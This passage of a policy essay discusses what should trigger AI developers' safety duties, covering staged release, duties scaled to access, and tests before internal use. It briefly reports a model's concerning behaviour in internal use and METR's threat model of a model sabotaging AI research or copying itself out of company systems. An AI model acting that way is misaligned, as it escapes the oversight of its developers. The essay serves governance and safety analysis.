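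OpenAI answered part of this criticism in its card for the next model by explaining that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses extra computing power to work in parallel. It therefore treats the results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks. This is reasonable if the extra computing power makes little difference to dangerous abilities. But customers pay more for Pro because it performs better, so OpenAI should have to show that the improvement doesn't extend to those abilities.

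All five tests can miss a release like this one if the model counts as already deployed. The same problem arises with updates. OpenAI published a separate safety document when it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, including its first dedicated tests for users under 18. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists similar addenda for later models, including one for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. If a developer updates a model without announcing it, outsiders have no event to tie a deadline to. For updates, a rule about material changes is more useful than a definition of deployment.

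### The case for gradual release

Companies released language models in stages well before they made the current pledges. In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists staged release as one of six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The paper is a common reference for the idea that release is a matter of degree.

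According to Solaiman, the time between release stages is for reducing risk, for instance by watching for malicious users and researching harms. The developer can also revoke access to a model on its own servers, but not to one that people have downloaded. To comply with a government directive, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after releasing them.

Early users also find faults that tests miss. For example, Anthropic gave its own staff wide access to Mythos Preview after the model passed a 24-hour review, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. If Anthropic had released the first version to the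 public, it would have exposed outsiders to those faults.

If every early release triggered the full set of duties, companies might skip that stage and launch to everyone at once, or keep models restricted to a few partners. Solaiman warns that closed releases concentrate power in the companies that control access, and fewer outside perspectives make a developer more likely to overlook harm to particular groups.

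Outside testers could also run out of time. If each of three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed the EU Code's 20 business days of outside evaluation, evaluating this one model would have filled all 12 weeks between its experimental release and general availability. Testers who had to examine every small trial would have less time for the releases that matter most.

These arguments support gradual release, but not every release that companies call gradual. OpenAI limited the abilities of the first GPT-2 model, and Anthropic limited both the users and the uses of Mythos Preview. But once Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all users of its app, there was no larger group of app users to protect by going slowly. The arguments apply much better to Deep Think, which Google released to selected testers first.

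Developers can also learn some things about a model without exposing anyone to it. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the last reply in each and counted how many replies broke OpenAI's rules. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on the previous model, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, with larger errors for rare problems. The method needs an existing product with many users, and developers can't learn from old conversations how people will behave once a model can do something new. But it weakens the claim that developers can learn how a model behaves with ordinary users only by releasing it publicly.

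### Duties that grow with access

The usual reply to the worry about discouraging gradual release is that a developer's duties can grow as it gives more people access. A company might check for dangerous abilities before its staff use a model widely, finish its risk assessment and write a short model card before outside organisations get access, and complete outside testing before a public release. A small trial would then require little work, and the company would do most of the work before the release that reaches the most people.

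GPT-5.6 had one card for its limited preview and an updated one for its wider release. Google's current framework similarly makes an exception for small, low-risk private releases.

Such a system replaces one disputed line with several, and a company could stop just short of the stage with the most expensive duties. Restricted access can also fail. In 2022, someone leaked the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, 12 days after the company opened a hosted version and before it planned to release the weights. Solaiman adds that users can share passwords or screens with people the developer never approved. If a company postpones its risk assessment until the last stage, people may gain that level of access before the assessment is done. That is a good reason to require the assessment early and expand only outside testing and public reporting as access widens.

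### An earlier trigger at internal use

Some researchers want the duties to begin before anyone outside the company has access. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) observes that companies will use the most advanced AI systems internally first. It defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and argues that "deploy" in many legal texts can mean more than public release. It proposes that companies write system cards before internal deployment as well.

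The internal stage can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the system card.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes three dangers that a model can pose before its public release. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals, for example by sabotaging AI research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Tests that a company runs just before a public launch come too late to prevent any of these. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories have to secure long before anyone uses them outside. It wants companies to at least test for dangerous abilities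 before widespread internal use.

METR's argument is strongest for models that can do AI research or act for long periods without supervision, because those can cause harm from inside a company. It is weaker for a model whose main danger is that an outsider might ask it for help with a weapon. A trigger based on internal use also comes too late for theft, because a model's weights can be stolen before anyone uses it. Good security addresses that risk better than an earlier safety report would.

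The practical objection is that internal use has no obvious starting point. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and their researchers have to use those versions to test them. Writing a full system card for each would take a lot of work and give readers little information. METR's phrase "widespread internal usage" exempts small experiments, but a company would still have to decide how many employees make usage widespread.

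Publishing a report on an unreleased model could also help thieves and competitors. METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asks companies to publish their policies for handling dangerous abilities, rather than every detail, and to protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company has broken its rules. Regulators can also receive reports in confidence, as California's law already provides for internal use.

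Anthropic introduced its 24-hour review because it worried that the model might damage internal systems, a risk that a test before public release would have missed. But the concerning behaviour appeared after the model had passed the review. According to IST, long tasks on networked computers were hard to test in advance. An early trigger would therefore need to require continued monitoring as well as a test on the first day.

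The existing pledges could already cover internal use, since Google's first Frontier Safety Framework applied the word "deployment" to large-scale internal use. But reading the Seoul commitments that broadly would have required companies to assess a model's risks before giving it to their staff, which few of them seem to have expected when they signed. A new duty with its own trigger would be clearer than a broader reading of an old one, and it would not require a company to publish a report when its employees start using a model.
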